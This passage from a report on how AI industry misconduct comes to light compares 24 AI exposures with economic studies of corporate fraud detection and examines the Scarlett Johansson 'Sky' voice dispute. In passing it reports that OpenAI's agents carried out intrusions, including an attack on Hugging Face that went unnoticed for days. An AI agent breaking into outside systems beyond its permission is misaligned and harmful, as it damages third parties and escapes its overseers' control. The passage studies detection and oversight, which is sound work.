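Quick corrections also fix less than they appear to. In February, May and July 2025, xAI removed a bad instruction within a day. The second and third episodes happened because removing one instruction did not fix how xAI reviewed and assembled its instructions.

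### Who detects corporate fraud

Economists have studied how corporate fraud becomes public, using far more cases than this report does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. It kept those against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million, along with a few other kinds. That left 216 frauds, which are called "alleged" because companies settle such suits before a verdict, usually without admitting anything.

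For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find who first set the exposure in motion, who was often not the most famous person involved. They credited the Enron scandal to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They credited the media only when reporters had found the story without a source, named or unnamed. By that standard, credit for exposing Meta's chatbot rules goes to whoever leaked them.

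People outside management revealed 152 of the 216 frauds, and no group dominated. Employees revealed 17% of the 152. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and stock analysts found about 14% each, followed by the media and industry regulators at 13% each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which have a formal duty to look for fraud, found fewer, at 10.5% and 7%.

Insiders account for seven of the 24 AI exposures, or 29%. That is higher than the comparison figure of 17%, but the sample is small, and the share would fall to 21% if two of those seven had come through other channels. A clearer difference is that AI has no equivalent of the short seller, who can find a flaw in a company's accounts and bet against its stock before telling anyone. The people who extracted Grok's prompt got some attention on X but had no comparable way to make money from what they found.

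Financial rewards made a large difference in the fraud cases. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Such claims are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. These rewards would be hard to extend to AI companies, because they come out of penalties, and much of the conduct in the 24 cases broke no law.

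Employees without such a reward were mostly worse off for speaking. Dyck and colleagues found that 45% of employee whistleblowers did not give their names. Of those who did, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or saw their duties change significantly. These whistleblowers had decided that speaking was worth it, so employees who stayed silent would probably have fared worse had they spoken.

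The results for auditors are relevant to the external evaluators that AI companies now invite in. Half the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors who had missed or kept quiet about a fraud. An evaluator such as METR is in a weaker position than an auditor, because a company that drops its evaluator is usually not legally required to hire another.

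Legal duties seem to have helped expose fraud. After a new standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. The researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed the same year, had any effect. The numbers are small, and the Enron scandal had alarmed people, so this is weak evidence about any single rule. But it is a reason to doubt the effectiveness of laws that only protect AI employees from retaliation.

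More recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and people outside the organisation, such as customers and suppliers, supplied about a third.

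The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when somebody detected it. The delay varied with the method:

- surveillance and monitoring: 6 months
- automated checks of transactions: 7 months
- tips: 12 months
- external audits: 18 months
- notification by the police: 24 months.

In ACFE's data, tips took twelve months to expose a fraud, which is close to the one-year median for leaks from AI companies. The match is probably a coincidence, because ACFE studies people who cheat their own employers. Those employers want to catch the culprit and have the records to do it, whereas in most of the AI cases the employer had something to hide.

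Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. These organisations probably differ in other ways too, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, which is little help if the conduct they are reporting is company policy that the supervisor is carrying out.

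### How much stays hidden

Every study of detected fraud leaves out fraud that was never caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the size of that omission using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large American companies used Andersen in 2001. After the scandal, they all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers were also suspicious of these companies. Other companies received more ordinary scrutiny.

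If both groups had been equally dishonest beforehand, and the extra scrutiny exposed everything at Andersen's former clients, then

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The sample had 2,757 large companies, 353 of them former Andersen clients. The former Andersen clients were about three times as likely to be caught on the two measures best suited to the method: frauds that auditors detected and corrections to published accounts. The detection rate in normal times is therefore about 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

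In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of the other companies were committing a securities fraud that eventually came to light. Dividing by the detection rate gives the share committing fraud, caught or not:

3.4% ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10%

For every company that was eventually caught, about two were not.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were as dishonest as other companies held up fairly well. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no worse than the others on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. In 2004–2006, after the extra attention had faded, there was no significant difference between the same groups.

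The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients is surely false, so 0.33 is an upper limit on the normal detection rate and 10% is a lower limit on the share of companies committing fraud. If only 80% of the frauds at those clients came out, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and roughly 13% of companies would have been committing fraud.

The study's detection rate doesn't justify multiplying the known AI cases by three. It describes large companies with public shares, audited accounts and lawyers who sue whenever the share price drops sharply, whereas OpenAI was privately owned throughout the events of 2024. The study also counts companies committing fraud in a given year, while the 24 AI exposures are separate acts, and half of them involve one company. The estimates depend heavily on the definition of misconduct. When Dyck and colleagues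 count corrections to accounts instead of securities fraud, they estimate that 41% of companies misreport in an average year.

AI has had one episode of sudden scrutiny that slightly resembles Andersen's collapse. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old runs and outsiders searched the web. By the end of September 2026, four sets of intrusions by OpenAI's agents were publicly known, and only the Hugging Face attack had become public before the searching began. An ordinary level of attention had therefore missed most of them. One in four can't be treated as a detection rate, though, because the search may not have found everything, and there is no comparison group, since nobody searched as hard for intrusions by agents from Anthropic, Google or xAI.

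### Scarlett Johansson and the "Sky" voice

Outsiders can also be wrong. On 20 May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, accused OpenAI of copying her voice for "Sky", one of ChatGPT's five voices. Sam Altman had twice asked her to work with the company, and when OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT on 13 May, he posted a single word, "her". Many listeners thought the resemblance was obvious, and some suggested that OpenAI had built the voice from recordings of the film.

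OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a chronology that is hard to reconcile with that theory:

- 10 May 2023: casting directors advertise for actors, and more than 400 recordings arrive within a week.
- June and July 2023: the five chosen actors record in San Francisco.
- 11 September 2023: Altman asks Johansson to become a sixth voice. She declines a week later.
- 25 September 2023: OpenAI releases the five voices, including Sky.
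- 10 May 2024: Altman contacts Johansson's team again.
- 19 May 2024: OpenAI stops using Sky.

The Washington Post examined documents and recordings and spoke to casting directors and the Sky actor's agent, which makes its account stronger evidence than a chronology from OpenAI alone. Its article, carried by The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, confirmed that OpenAI had hired the actor months before Altman first approached Johansson. The reporters listened to the actor's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actor.

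OpenAI supplied the documents, and the agent spoke anonymously, so this evidence is weaker than what an independent search of the company's files would provide. It is still enough to treat the claim that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice as refuted.

Whether OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's remains disputed. A company can cast a soundalike before it approaches the star. The intellectual property lawyer Mark Humphrey told the Post that Altman's social media post and his late approach to her would both count against OpenAI. Joanne Jang, who led work on ChatGPT's behaviour, said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the final choice of voices, and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting.

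The order of events also weakens the obvious legal comparison, the singer Bette Midler's case against Ford. In the 1980s Ford hired an impersonator after Midler refused to perform in an advertisement, and the courts sided with her, whereas OpenAI had chosen its actor before Johansson refused.

Measuring the voices did not settle the question either. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses. BTPM (2024), a public broadcaster, reports that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were, which leaves about 12 actresses who were at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer than Johansson. Another specialist found no match between Sky and Johansson, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024). A strong resemblance is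 evidence that listeners weren't imagining the similarity, but it can't show where a voice came from.

If the accusation had held up, its exposure lag would have been 238 days, from Sky's release to Johansson's statement, and its correction lag would have been −1 day. According to Johansson, OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to withdraw the voice after her lawyers wrote to Altman (Fortune, 2024). A fast correction is poor evidence of guilt, because a company may drop a product feature that isn't worth a dispute even if the accusation is mistaken.

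OpenAI helped itself here by answering with dates that a newspaper could check, but it has not always done so. When Reuters reported in July 2026 on how long OpenAI had taken to notice the Hugging Face attack, the company said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, so readers could not check the claim (Smith, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*).

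Only three of the main claims in the 24 cases are disputed, but the choice of cases makes exposure look more reliable than it is. People keep writing about accusations that turn out to be true and tend to forget unfounded ones.

### Conduct that leaves no trace

Known cases over-represent conduct that leaves evidence where outsiders can find it. Eleven of the 24 exposures rest on material that anyone could inspect. Outsiders will repeatedly catch a chatbot that praises its owner in public, but they may never learn that a manager quietly canceled a safety test. Most insiders never talk, and the table includes hidden conduct of this kind only when one did.

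The same bias affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI is involved in 12 of the 24 cases and Google is the main subject of one. OpenAI may well have behaved worse, but it also has the best-known chatbot, a large group of former employees who already know reporters, and a history that makes new sources easier to believe. Google's count could be low because it behaved well or because its staff kept quiet.

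Recent conduct also looks quicker to detect than it is. All the conduct in the table known to have begun in 2025 or later was exposed within 103 days, but conduct that began in 2025 and stayed secret for as long as the exit agreements did would not become public until 2029 at the earliest.

Dyck and colleagues also point out that a fraud may never become public if the company catches it early. Some AI companies presumably stop bad conduct in the same way. The public record omits these successes, so it makes internal controls look less effective than they are. Even detected fraud seems to stay largely private, since the media were alerted in only 1% of ACFE's cases.

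A company's own disclosures could fill some of these gaps, but the company chooses what goes into them. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that companies should therefore be required to disclose incidents like the one on DseWiki. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare incident supports that argument.
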